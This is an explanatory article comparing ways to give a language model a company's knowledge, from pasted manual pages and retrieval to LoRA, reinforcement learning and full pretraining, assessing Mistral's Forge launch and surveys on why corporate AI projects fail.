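# Do companies need their own custom-trained language models?

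## How a language model can be given a company's knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies use them to answer employees' questions, draft documents and write code. Many rent a frontier model, one of the strongest general-purpose models available at the time, through its vendor's interface. Others download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does, and a company that downloads a model can train them further. A custom-trained model is one whose weights have been changed by training on a single organisation's data. In March 2026 the French company Mistral AI launched *Forge*, a service for building such models, which revived the question of whether a company needs one. The answer depends partly on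 how a model is given the company's knowledge. Some methods change only the text the model receives, and others change its weights.

### What public text teaches a model, and what it leaves out

Training begins with pretraining on a large body of text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its notice on model training that software first breaks the text into tokens, chunks often only a few characters long. The model then learns to predict each token from those before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Over many repetitions, the model learns syntax, the connections between words and basic facts about the world. Only the weights remain after training. According to Anthropic, models "do not store text like a database" and cannot consult their training data.

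Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was trained on more than ten trillion tokens of text, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), open-source software, technical documentation and some private datasets. They probably also include many of the machine manuals that manufacturers publish.

A company's internal manuals, source code and records of decisions are mostly behind a login, and Anthropic's crawler does not go past passwords or paywalls. A vendor does not necessarily train on these documents when employees use its product, either. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI does not train on its business customers' workspace data by default. AI companies do, however, buy the archives of liquidated firms, typically paying between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars for their chat messages,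 emails and code, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. Such archives can teach a model how office work goes in general, but they contain nothing about the current machines of a firm that is still in business.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Suppose a press in a metal parts factory shows the fault code F-317. The factory's engineers assigned the code, and only their internal manual explains it. The manual says that the coolant filter has clogged and the operator should change it. A year later, the engineers fit a new type of pump and revise the manual. F-317 now means that the pump is failing and the operator must shut the press down at once. An operator who follows the old manual will change the filter instead, and the pump will be destroyed.

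The meaning of F-317 is a fact that someone can look up, provided they find the right page.

The factory's presses also run on scripts in a control language that its engineers invented. An ordinary document can list the commands, but writing a working script is a skill that people learn by practice. Public text may contain no examples of a private language like this.

Some of a company's knowledge has never been written down, such as a technician's ability to tell from the pitch of a pump that an alarm is false. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell", which *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) takes as its starting point. No method can give a model this knowledge until somebody turns it into data. That paper proposes using a language model to infer the unstated rules from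 experts' recorded behaviour. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for the energy sector, uses structured interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which experts describe their reasoning while they solve a problem. Some of the raw material may already exist in an untidy form, such as the chat threads, voice notes and recorded calls that *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) points to.

### Text in the prompt

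Researchers call an answer closed-book when it comes from the model's weights alone, with no documents supplied. A general model asked about F-317 this way can only respond that it lacks the information or make a guess, perhaps based on another manufacturer's published F-317.

The simplest way to give a model a company's knowledge is to paste the relevant manual page into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. This changes the model's input but not its weights. It works because of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without further training. In *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) recount how OpenAI's GPT-3 could perform a new task after a few worked examples in its prompt. The method needs no data beyond the page, but the model has to process the page again at every use.

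When an employee pastes a page of the manual into the prompt, the model answers from that page, so replacing last year's page with the revised one changes the answer from "the filter" to "the pump". The employee can update the information by opening the current file, knows where the answer came from, and evidently had access to the source. But the employee must already know which page matters. Pasting in the whole manual avoids that choice but can make the answer less accurate. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall details from their input less accurately as the input grows.

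### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates the choice of page. Usually, software first splits the company's documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages that match best and copies them into the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. The search can match words or meaning. To match meaning, it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Word matching is safer for a fault code, because a search by meaning may barely distinguish the entry for F-371 from the entry for another code.

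Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) requires a company's documents in readable form but no training examples. Guruprakash and Krithika call RAG the default pattern for answering questions about documents that the model's vendor did not train it on. They add that RAG moves the reliability problem to the search, because a model given the wrong passage will quote it faithfully.

The answer for F-317 changes once the new manual replaces the old one in the index. If nobody removes the old edition, the search may return the page from each edition. The model then has to choose between them using any dates in the passages, and a passage from the middle of a manual may not include one.

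Because the system has a record of what it retrieved, it can link to its sources. A link shows that a passage was in the input, but the answer may not follow from that passage, and OpenAI tells users to review the links before relying on an answer. The system can also apply permissions to individual documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, an Azure AI Search index can store a list of who may read each document. For every query, the service checks these lists against the user's identity and leaves out anything that user may not see. Changes to a user's rights affect the search results only after the index is next synchronised.

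### Agents with search and other tools

An agent is a model that works in several steps and uses tools such as search, files and company software. Basic RAG searches once and then answers, but an agent can read the results and search again if something is missing. Everything it finds enters the model through the input, so the weights still do not change.

After the revision, an agent asked about F-317 might search the shared drive, find two editions of the manual and open the newer one. It might then query the maintenance database to check whether this press has the new pump yet. Anthropic lists folder structures and timestamps among the clues that help agents infer what a file is for. An agent that opens the live file doesn't depend on an index that may be outdated, so it can use an update as soon as someone saves it. However, searching this way is slower, and an agent with poor tools or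 guidance can fill its input with results from fruitless searches.

A log of the files an agent opened lets people trace its answer back to those files. An agent that runs under the employee's own account can open only the files that employee is allowed to open, whereas one that runs under a shared account with broad rights could give the employee information from files they aren't allowed to see.

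Companies can also write procedures for agents to load. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls such a procedure a "skill" and compares it to an onboarding guide for a new employee. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts and reference sheets. The agent starts with only the name and description of each skill in its input and loads the rest when a task needs it. The factory could put its command list and a dozen tested scripts into one folder. Agent Skills, the open standard for this format, keeps the folders under version control, so an engineer can update a procedure by editing a file and colleagues can see what changed. The agent then has instructions and examples for the private language, though it has not been trained to use that language.

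### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) defines it as continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The dataset contains examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions with good answers or, for the control language, descriptions of a job paired with scripts that do it. Training makes each token of the wanted answer more probable.

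Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. As *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) sets out, the method leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many as W. Using so few numbers relies on a hypothesis, described in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), that the changes from fine-tuning have a low intrinsic rank, meaning that a few independent directions of change are enough. The added matrices form an adapter, a small file that a company can attach to the model or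 remove.

To teach the model what code F-317 means, the factory writes questions about it in many wordings, each with the answer "clogged filter, change it". If the training works, the model can answer without looking at the manual. When the manual changes, the model keeps giving the old answer until the factory rewrites the examples, trains it again and tests the result. An engineer can't correct the answer by hand because the weights contain no labelled entry for F-317. In its notice on model training, Anthropic warns that it may not always be possible to correct a false personal detail in Claude's outputs when someone asks.

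A closed-book answer has no source page to link to. The factory can record which documents went into training, but that record doesn't show where a particular answer came from. Access is also all or nothing. Under the rule Bhatt and colleagues give for models tuned on sensitive documents, a person may use the model only if that person may read every one of those documents. Otherwise an employee outside the personnel department could get confidential pay policies out of a model trained on them, even by accident or in paraphrase. A company therefore has to choose a group of users and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Adding supplier contracts to the factory's training data would shut out every operator who may not read them, and a model for the whole workforce could learn only from documents the whole workforce may read.

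### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights according to how the attempts score. The company supplies the tasks and a way to score the attempts, but doesn't have to write out the right answers. People can score outputs by ranking them, or a program can do the scoring. For the factory's control language, a simulator could run each script and check whether the part comes out right. Developers also simulate whole workplaces. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes "RL gyms" built from real company data, in which agents practice office tasks such as planning a coworker's birthday celebration.

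This suits skills better than private facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) explains why for GRPO, one form of reinforcement learning. GRPO learns about the answer only from the scores of the model's own attempts, so it can't teach a private fact that the model never produces. If no attempt at F-317 mentions the filter, every attempt fails and there is nothing to reinforce. The model might guess the filter, since clogged filters are a common fault. But the answer it learned would go out of date when the manual changed, and the factory would have to change the scoring and train again.

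The factory could instead reward the model for searching the manual, checking the date of the edition and answering from the newest page. The model would then learn the habit of searching, while the meaning of F-317 would stay in the manual. Such a model can answer correctly before and after the revision without retraining, and its answers can include a link. The permission rule for tuned models still applies to any confidential material used in the practice tasks.

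### Continued pretraining, forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining resumes an existing model's training in next-token prediction, using large amounts of raw text to teach it a subject. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the text as unlabelled, meaning that nobody has to pair it with questions and answers. The factory could use its manuals, maintenance logs and code more or less as they are.

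The meaning of F-317 is then one sentence among millions of words. The model may learn the vocabulary of the manuals and still miss that sentence, or reproduce it only when a question resembles the original wording. After the revision, the factory can train the model on the new edition, but the old one has already affected the weights, which don't record the date of either edition. If the model answers without looking up the manual, it might name the filter, the pump or some mixture of the two. Tracing and restricting answers is as hard as with a fine-tuned model, and because the training set includes more documents, it is less likely that any one employee is allowed to read them all.

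Training on new material can also damage old abilities, which is called forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so fitting them to new data can overwrite ones that earlier tasks depend on, as *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains. The factory's model might handle maintenance logs fluently but reason less well about everything else. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples carries this risk too. Some forgetting would be welcome for the old meaning of F-317, but ordinary training gives no reliable way to choose what the model forgets.

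A common countermeasure to forgetting is replay, which mixes general data into the new training. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes two sources for this data: stored pretraining data, and text generated to stand in for it. Jupiter-N, which was built on the open model Nemotron 3 Super, used both. Its training combined some of the base model's published training data with text that the unmodified model had written (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). Kotha and Liang (2026) note in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that the original data are usually unavailable, so they substitute similar public text. Replay also lengthens the training. If a fraction ρ of the steps goes to general data, covering the same company text takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so one-fifth replay requires a quarter more. A company that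 replays its own older documents should first remove superseded pages, or each run will train the model on outdated information again.

### Training from scratch

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn grammar, arithmetic and common knowledge as well as the company's business. No factory's archive contains close to ten trillion tokens, so the company adds a great deal of general text and decides how much of its own to mix in, and when. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the company DatologyAI, describes one recipe, which is to include the specialised data from the start as a small share of the training text, repeat them up to 50 times during pretraining, and then fine-tune on the same data.

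A company that trains a model from scratch chooses all the training data and can keep a complete record of it. It still cannot trace a closed-book answer to a page, and the reasoning behind the permission rule applies to every confidential document in the training data. If the manual was among the repeated texts, the model may well have learned that F-317 means a clogged filter. After the revision, the factory would normally train the finished model further, because starting over would cost as much as the first run, but the old meaning could survive the correction. The factory also has no earlier version without the old page to return to, as it would if it had taught the code through a removable LoRA adapter. The only certain way to get one is to remove the page from the training data and train again from scratch.

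## Mistral Forge: the claim and the product

Mistral AI announced Forge on 17 March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's annual technology conference. Mistral and its competitors already sold fine-tuning through online interfaces. Forge adds continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with software for preparing data and testing the results. Customers can also pay for Mistral's researchers to join their teams.

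### What customers get

A customer first turns its records into training data. According to Mistral AI's product page, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, Forge can generate extra examples in a company's own terminology, including cases that matter in production but rarely appear in real records. The press factory could use this to write many questions about a fault that occurs only twice in its logs. Someone would still have to check the generated answers, because the model would learn wrong ones just as readily.

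According to VentureBeat, training can then go through pretraining on large internal datasets, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. Forge also offers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In the online version, ODPO, the pairs come from the model's own latest answers. The product page also lists LoRA, a cheaper way to adapt a model.

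Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that Forge gives customers the training recipes Mistral uses for its own flagship models. These include ways of mixing data and of spreading training over many processors. In her view, open-source tools offer only generic configurations.

The evaluation tools score a model on the company's own measures instead of public benchmarks. Regression suites test whether performance drops when the data, prompts or model version change, so they could reveal forgetting. Forge also keeps versions of models, datasets and training runs, so a customer can go back to an earlier model if a new one is worse.

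Customers can train on Mistral's machines or in their own data centres. If they use their own, Salamanca said, Mistral sees none of the data and does not charge for computing. It charges a licence fee for the platform and charges extra for optional data services and "forward-deployed scientists", researchers who work alongside the customer's staff. VentureBeat's article gives no amounts.

Mistral named six early customers. Only three are ordinary commercial companies: ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips; Ericsson, which makes telecom equipment; and Reply, an Italian consulting firm. The others are the European Space Agency and two Singaporean organisations: DSO National Laboratories, which does defence research, and HTX, the technology agency for the police, prisons and border control. ASML had led Mistral's funding round in September 2025, so its use of the product is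 weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a firm with no stake in Mistral.

### Three claims in one argument

TechCrunch's report on the launch, which BusinessGhana republished, opens by stating that most corporate AI projects fail because the models "don't understand their business". This combines two claims, that most projects fail and that they fail because the models lack institutional knowledge. The case for Forge also depends on a third claim, that training supplies this knowledge better than retrieval does, because a company could accept the first two and still choose retrieval.

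The opening sentence is TechCrunch's wording, not Mistral's. Another news report, *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap*, opens similarly, with a "graveyard" of failed projects. Mistral's announcement was more modest. In the passages quoted in Feedbagel's *Mistral AI Launches Forge*, Mistral contrasts models trained mainly on public data with the engineering standards, compliance policies and years of internal decisions that companies rely on. Neither those passages nor the summary in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* mentions failed projects.

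Salamanca told VentureBeat that "a lot of the existing models can get you very far." But she argued that competitors can use the same models, so a company that wants an advantage over them has to build on its proprietary information. Her argument could be true even if most AI projects succeeded.

General models almost certainly lack private knowledge, but this may not be why projects fail. Only evidence from the projects themselves could show that it is. Training is also not the only way to give a model this knowledge, because a company can put the relevant manual page in the prompt.

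On the third claim, Salamanca mostly compared Forge with lighter training. She said that fine-tuning through an online interface gets a customer to a proof of concept, but that reaching the intended performance takes more advanced methods. She came closest to discussing retrieval when VentureBeat suggested connecting a frontier model to company systems through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that makes outside data or software available to models through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Salamanca replied that some customers' problems are "things that no MCP server would ever solve".

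Her remark is more plausible for skills than for facts. A model can answer a question about F-317 if a server gives it the current manual page. The server can also supply the command list for the factory's control language, but a model that was never trained on the language may still write poor scripts. Salamanca went on to argue that agents need training too, for instance through reinforcement learning that improves how they reason. Such training is compatible with retrieval, since it can reward good searching.

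*Own Your Intelligence*, an aicentral newsletter article about Forge, makes a fuller case against retrieval. An agent that applies company policy over a dozen steps may have to look something up at each one, and a wrong or outdated document can lead to mistakes in later steps. If each lookup succeeds 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all twelve will succeed in about 78 percent of cases (0.98¹²). The article proposes putting the knowledge in the model's weights so that the agent needs no lookups. But the same calculation applies to a model that recalls each rule correctly 98 percent of the time, so the trained model would do better only if its recall were more reliable than the search.

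### What "from scratch" means

According to TechCrunch, Mistral says Forge lets companies train models from scratch. *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap* also uses the phrase "from scratch", which taken literally would mean starting from random weights.

TechCrunch reports that customers build their models from Mistral's library of open-weight models, including Mistral Small 4. Mistral's chief technologist, Timothée Lacroix, said that a small model cannot be as good as a large one on every topic, and that customisation lets Mistral choose "what we emphasize and what we drop". A company could make that choice by adapting a finished model. The product page lists LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, which also start from an existing model.

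Some of the confusion comes from the word "pre-training", which can mean training a model from scratch or continuing to pretrain an existing one on more data. On its custom training page, *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control*, Mistral AI advertises everything from fine-tuning to "full pre-training" and offers to help customers design new foundation models. A customer with enough data and money may therefore be able to train a model from scratch. Mistral also describes HTX as building its own series of models, Phoenix, "pre-trained" on text about Singapore. But HTX made the latest one, Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, by continuing to train an existing model, Mistral Medium 3.1.

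Mistral has since published its own evidence in favour of starting from an existing model, though the model it tested is not a language model. *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)* introduces a model that predicts how cars deform in a frontal collision. Adapting it to a finer simulation grid than any in its original training data took one-eighteenth of the data needed to train a model from scratch. Mistral plans to let customers fine-tune it through Forge.

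### Manuscripts, telecom code and a hedge fund

Salamanca gave VentureBeat three examples of work that general models could not do. In the first, Mistral trained a model to fill in missing text in a public institution's damaged ancient manuscripts. She said available models had failed because they had "never seen the data". The institution's researchers now use the model, which Salamanca said helps them publish faster.

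She did not name the institution, but it was probably the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which worked with Mistral and a company in the Reply group to develop Apollo, a model for Ancient Greek. The Academy's *Decoding Antiquity* describes a model trained on 600 million words of historical Greek and optimised for restoring text. *Apollo*, a talk abstract by Dolganov and Smith, explains that they trained the model specifically to restore missing text with known words on both sides. Standard training does not directly teach this skill, because next-token prediction uses only the text before a gap.

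Dolganov and Smith say their training data is the largest collection of open-access Greek they know of, which they expanded with automated transcriptions. If Apollo is the model Salamanca meant, it learned mostly from public text in a specialised field, not from an institution's private knowledge. *Instruct-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Ancient Greek Papyrology and Epigraphy* (2024) describes a lighter way to attempt the task, which is to fine-tune existing models on a simple template where the model writes the missing words at the end of the sequence.

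The headline figures in Mistral AI's *Austrian Academy of Sciences and Mistral* (2026) are the size of the training text, the number of unread papyri in the world (more than a million) and a promised time of "hours, not years" to restore an inscription. None of them measures how often Apollo, the restoration model, is right, though researchers can easily test this by hiding words that survive on a papyrus and counting how many the model restores correctly.

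The second example was Ericsson, which has code in an internal language that no off-the-shelf model had been trained on, according to Salamanca. Mistral adapted Codestral, its programming model, to translate the old code into a modern language. Ericsson's problem is close to the factory's problem with its control language, and this is the strongest of the three examples for a company deciding whether to train a model. Salamanca said that migrating the code by hand takes a year and that each engineer needs six months of preparation. She gave no comparable figures for the model, saying only that it makes the process "more scalable and faster".

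The two companies' announcements describe the project's purpose but not its results. When the partnership became public in February 2026, Ericsson called itself a design partner for Mistral's customisation platform and listed code translation, research on 6G networks and custom agents as targets. Mistral AI's *Ericsson applies advanced, customized AI to make networks smarter and more efficient* (2026), published in May, still describes what the initial work "targets". It would be useful to know what share of translated programs pass the same tests as the originals. Ericsson could then give a frontier model the language's documentation and some sample translations, and compare how many of its programs pass.

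In the third example, Mistral worked with a hedge fund that uses its own language for quantitative finance. Mistral helped the fund develop custom benchmarks, then used reinforcement learning to train a model to outperform on them. Salamanca gave no scores and did not name the models in the comparison. If the fund did not keep some test tasks out of the training, the model may do better on the benchmarks than on other tasks in the language. According to aicentral's newsletter, the language was too specialised for retrieval, but VentureBeat's interview does not mention anyone trying retrieval.

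### Phoenix, the best-documented case

HTX and Mistral have published much more about Phoenix. Their collaboration began in March 2025, a year before the launch of Forge. Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) names Forge as the platform HTX uses for training. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), by HTX and Mistral, describes how they adapted Mistral Medium 3.1 to Singapore. The resulting model has 123 billion weights and handles text and images.

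| Training stage | Tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | Regional languages and knowledge |
| Long-context training | 250 billion | Inputs of up to 131,072 tokens |
| Instruction tuning | About 16 billion | Conversation, summaries and questions about documents |
| Domain training | About 22 billion | Singapore's culture, policies and laws |
| ODPO | 5 billion | Alignment of the model's behaviour |

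HTX trained the model on its own machines. In the first stage, 53 percent of the tokens were multilingual text covering twelve languages. The team repeated essential sources such as Singapore's legislation up to four times and reduced the share of broad web text. To limit forgetting, it also replayed part of the base model's original pretraining data. HTX had access to this data because it worked with the model's developer, whereas most companies that adapt an open-weight model have to use substitutes.

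For the domain training, local annotators corrected image descriptions that were accurate but too general. A "playground" became the "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground", and a "fire engine" became an "electric pump ladder". To teach policy and law, the team had frontier models write questions and answers based only on documents from public databases. A filter then removed answers that departed from the source.

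Phoenix outperformed two open-weight models of similar size, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS, on tests of knowledge about Singapore, and the report describes its general abilities as competitive for its size. This is good evidence that continued pretraining on a very large scale can add regional knowledge to a strong model without ruining its other abilities. But no model could search the web in the Singapore tests, so they show only that Phoenix answered better from memory than models without special training in the subject. A model that can look up the relevant law might compare differently, and the tests didn't include one.

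HTX left out web search because it will run Phoenix on air-gapped machines, which have no internet connection. Mistral concludes on its customer page that the critical knowledge has to be in the weights. That does not follow for documents HTX can store locally. For example, HTX could copy Singapore's statutes onto the machines and run a RAG system there. Training has a clearer advantage when no single document holds the answer, such as when the model has to recognise a local landmark or follow a conversation in Malay.

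Phoenix is also an imperfect test of the claim about institutional knowledge. Mistral says that HTX refined the models on proprietary data, but the laws and policies described in the technical report came from public sources. Much of what Phoenix learned is about a country that general models cover thinly. A manufacturer's fault codes, by contrast, involve far less text and change more often.

### How analysts responded

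In *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models* (2026), Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, sees a real but narrow market for Forge. He describes the thesis behind the product as "RAG is a workaround, not a solution". Patience agrees that companies have run into RAG's limits: the systems still make things up, searching slows the answers, and upkeep grows with the collection of documents. In his view, training the model addresses these problems directly. Training does remove the search delay, but a model that answers from memory can also make things up, and someone still has to retrain and retest it when the documents change.

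Patience expects full custom training to make sense where specialised knowledge is a competitive advantage, as in drug research, chip design, some legal analysis and classified defence work. For customer service, he thinks a general model with well-structured prompts or light fine-tuning is enough. His main practical objection is that training needs clean, well-governed data, which Futurum's survey suggests many companies lack. He also asks whether the choice of model will matter less as companies turn to agents that can call any frontier model, and whether a proprietary model will then be worth maintaining. Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) also warns of extra work in governance, staffing and managing a model over its life.

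In the trade magazine CIO's *Mistral launches Forge to help enterprises build their own AI models* (2026), another analyst, Tulika Sheel of Kadence International, says that building a model from scratch is realistic only for a few large companies with AI talent, big budgets and unusual data. She expects most others to find fine-tuning and RAG cheaper and more practical, with exceptions in regulated industries, multilingual settings and specialised work such as law and healthcare. Her cost objection applies less to customers who use Forge to train a LoRA adapter than to those who train a whole model.

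Faisal Kawoosa of Techarc doubts that companies are ready. He argues that they are still working out what to do with AI, and he expected experiments but no serious deployments for at least two years. HTX is an exception, and was already running Phoenix models on its internal platform by May 2026. Mistral says officers use AI there to summarise incident reports and classify documents. But HTX is a state agency that started a year before the launch, so its progress is a poor guide to how soon an ordinary company could do the same.

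Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research is the most favourable. He argues that fully customised models, with unneeded weights pruned, can give more accurate and relevant answers than frontier models with RAG. He also thinks that existing models tuned for finance, law or healthcare do not give customers the control over data that they increasingly want. The article reports no measurements to support the accuracy claim, but the point about control does not depend on that claim.

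Amazon announced a similar service, Nova Forge, in December 2025. Patience describes its aim in much the same terms, as giving companies the tools to build their own proprietary frontier models. Salamanca objects to the training tools of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in general, saying that they run only in the cloud and expose too few of the controls that serious training requires. The cloud restriction would rule these tools out for HTX, which needs everything on its own machines. It would matter less to a company that already keeps its data in Amazon's cloud.

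Patience asked whether Mistral would publish accuracy comparisons between Forge-trained models and rival models with RAG within two quarters, or by about the end of September 2026. The Phoenix results do not provide this comparison, because they compare models without search. A fair test would give both sides the same company documents and questions, and repeat the questions after the documents had changed. It would also include a Forge-trained model with access to search, because a company that pays for training can still use retrieval.

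## Why company AI projects fail: what the surveys show

According to some press accounts of Forge, most company AI projects fail because the models do not understand the business. The best-known failure rate, 95 percent, comes from a July 2025 report for NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops protocols for networks of AI agents.

### Where the 95 percent comes from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, drew on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. According to their summary, 95 percent of organisations are "getting zero return" on generative AI. The closest thing to a source for this number is a chart of how far organisations got with two kinds of tool:

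| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools, custom-built or bought | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 percent figure excludes the first row and counts organisations that never tried a task-specific tool as failures. If the percentages are shares of all organisations, as the summary's wording suggests, 80 percent never ran a pilot, and one in four of those that did succeeded. Challapally and colleagues calculate this success rate for chatbots, at about 83 percent, but not for task-specific tools. They don't say how many organisations the chart covers. If it covers the 52 they interviewed, 5 percent is two or three organisations.

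The report has two definitions of success. Under the chart, a task-specific tool counts as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and returns were measured six months after the pilot. A tool could miss either standard and still save some money. The six-month limit also works against large companies, which, according to the report, took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. The appendix includes the caveat that six months may be too short for complex systems. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) makes this limit central to its defence of enterprise AI.

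Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, read the MIT NANDA report several times and could not find the source of its 95 percent figure. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes his demand that NANDA release its data or retract the report. Raynovich also suspects a commercial motive, because the report recommends agents with memory and lists NANDA's own protocol as part of the infrastructure for them. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) mentions the same conflict of interest, but Kahn saw no sign that it had skewed the results.

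Other surveys give very different rates because they define success differently. In Wharton's 2025 survey, three out of four leaders saw positive returns on generative AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 37 percent of whom credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit. Only about 6 percent credited it with 5 percent or more of that profit and also called its effect significant. Large, company-wide gains seem rare, but "95 percent fail" is a poor description of the evidence.

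### Tools that do not learn

Challapally and colleagues mostly blame a "learning gap". They write that most generative AI systems do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time. Kahn takes the phrase to mean that people and organisations do not know how to use the tools. The report partly supports both readings. When Challapally and colleagues asked executives and users how often they met various obstacles, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second.

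One of their interviewees, a corporate lawyer, shows why a complaint about output is hard to interpret. Her firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts, yet she preferred ChatGPT for drafting. The vendor said the tool used the same underlying technology as ChatGPT. She disliked the product around the model, which gave her rigid summaries and little control over the output. But she would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

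A custom-trained model would not solve that problem by itself, because it would also repeat a mistake until the next round of training. A system that saves the lawyer's corrections as notes and loads the relevant ones into the prompt could apply them the next day.

Another finding fits Mistral's argument better. The projects that struggled often involved complex internal logic or "optimization based on proprietary heuristics", meaning a company's own rules of thumb. A model trained on public text would not have learned these rules. But tools that needed extensive customisation also tended to stall at the pilot stage, while the successful ones needed little setup. The customisation may have caused the trouble, or companies may have customised most where the task was hardest.

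The report also says that partnerships with outside vendors reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for internal builds. It is unclear whether these figures are success rates, because a table elsewhere in the report labels nearly identical figures as shares of all deployments. The report also cautions that companies that buy systems may differ in skill or appetite for risk from companies that build them.

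This comparison is weak evidence about custom training, because an internal build can be a search system around a rented model and a vendor can supply a custom-trained one. A Forge customer whose staff work alongside Mistral's researchers would probably belong in a third group, the hybrids, for which there was too little data to give a figure.

### What other studies blame

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 study by the American policy institute RAND, covers machine learning in general and draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. The researchers cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, but did not measure the rate themselves. They sort the causes into failures of leadership, failures that start with the technical staff, poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, and technology that is not ready for the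 task. They found that many leaders were unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning data.

The people RAND interviewed had experience building models, so they were probably describing many projects that failed despite having a model trained on the organisation's own data. However, the interviewees may have been more willing to blame their managers than themselves, and most of their experience predates today's language models.

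In the most recent survey, which McKinsey ran in May and June 2026, 37 percent of respondents reported an effect on operating profit. That was about the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI at scale. But 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. General models are evidently useful to individual employees even where the company sees no profit from them.

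Tinkoff and colleagues compared the most successful 6 percent with everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the successful group had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful group was also twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and a defined way of measuring results. None of the eleven practices compared was training a model. The closest was building a structured map of the company's data, which helps software find and interpret it. The successful group had only 92 members. Redesign may also be partly a result of success, because a company that already profits from AI may be more willing to reorganise around it. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports a similar diagnosis from Accenture, that companies are changing their processes more slowly than they are adding AI.

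*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 successful deployments instead of failures. In 77 percent of cases, the hardest challenges were change management, data quality and process redesign, according to *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*, a summary by the software vendor MCPBundles. Without a comparable set of failed deployments, the study cannot show that handling these challenges well caused the successes.

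The People Space's *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from* describes one case in which a company's first attempt to use AI in recruitment failed, partly because the workflow needed redesigning. Before the second attempt, leaders mapped the process and chose a problem that recruiters badly wanted solved. Screening time then fell from three hours per role to three minutes. The company had also won the chief executive's backing by then, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

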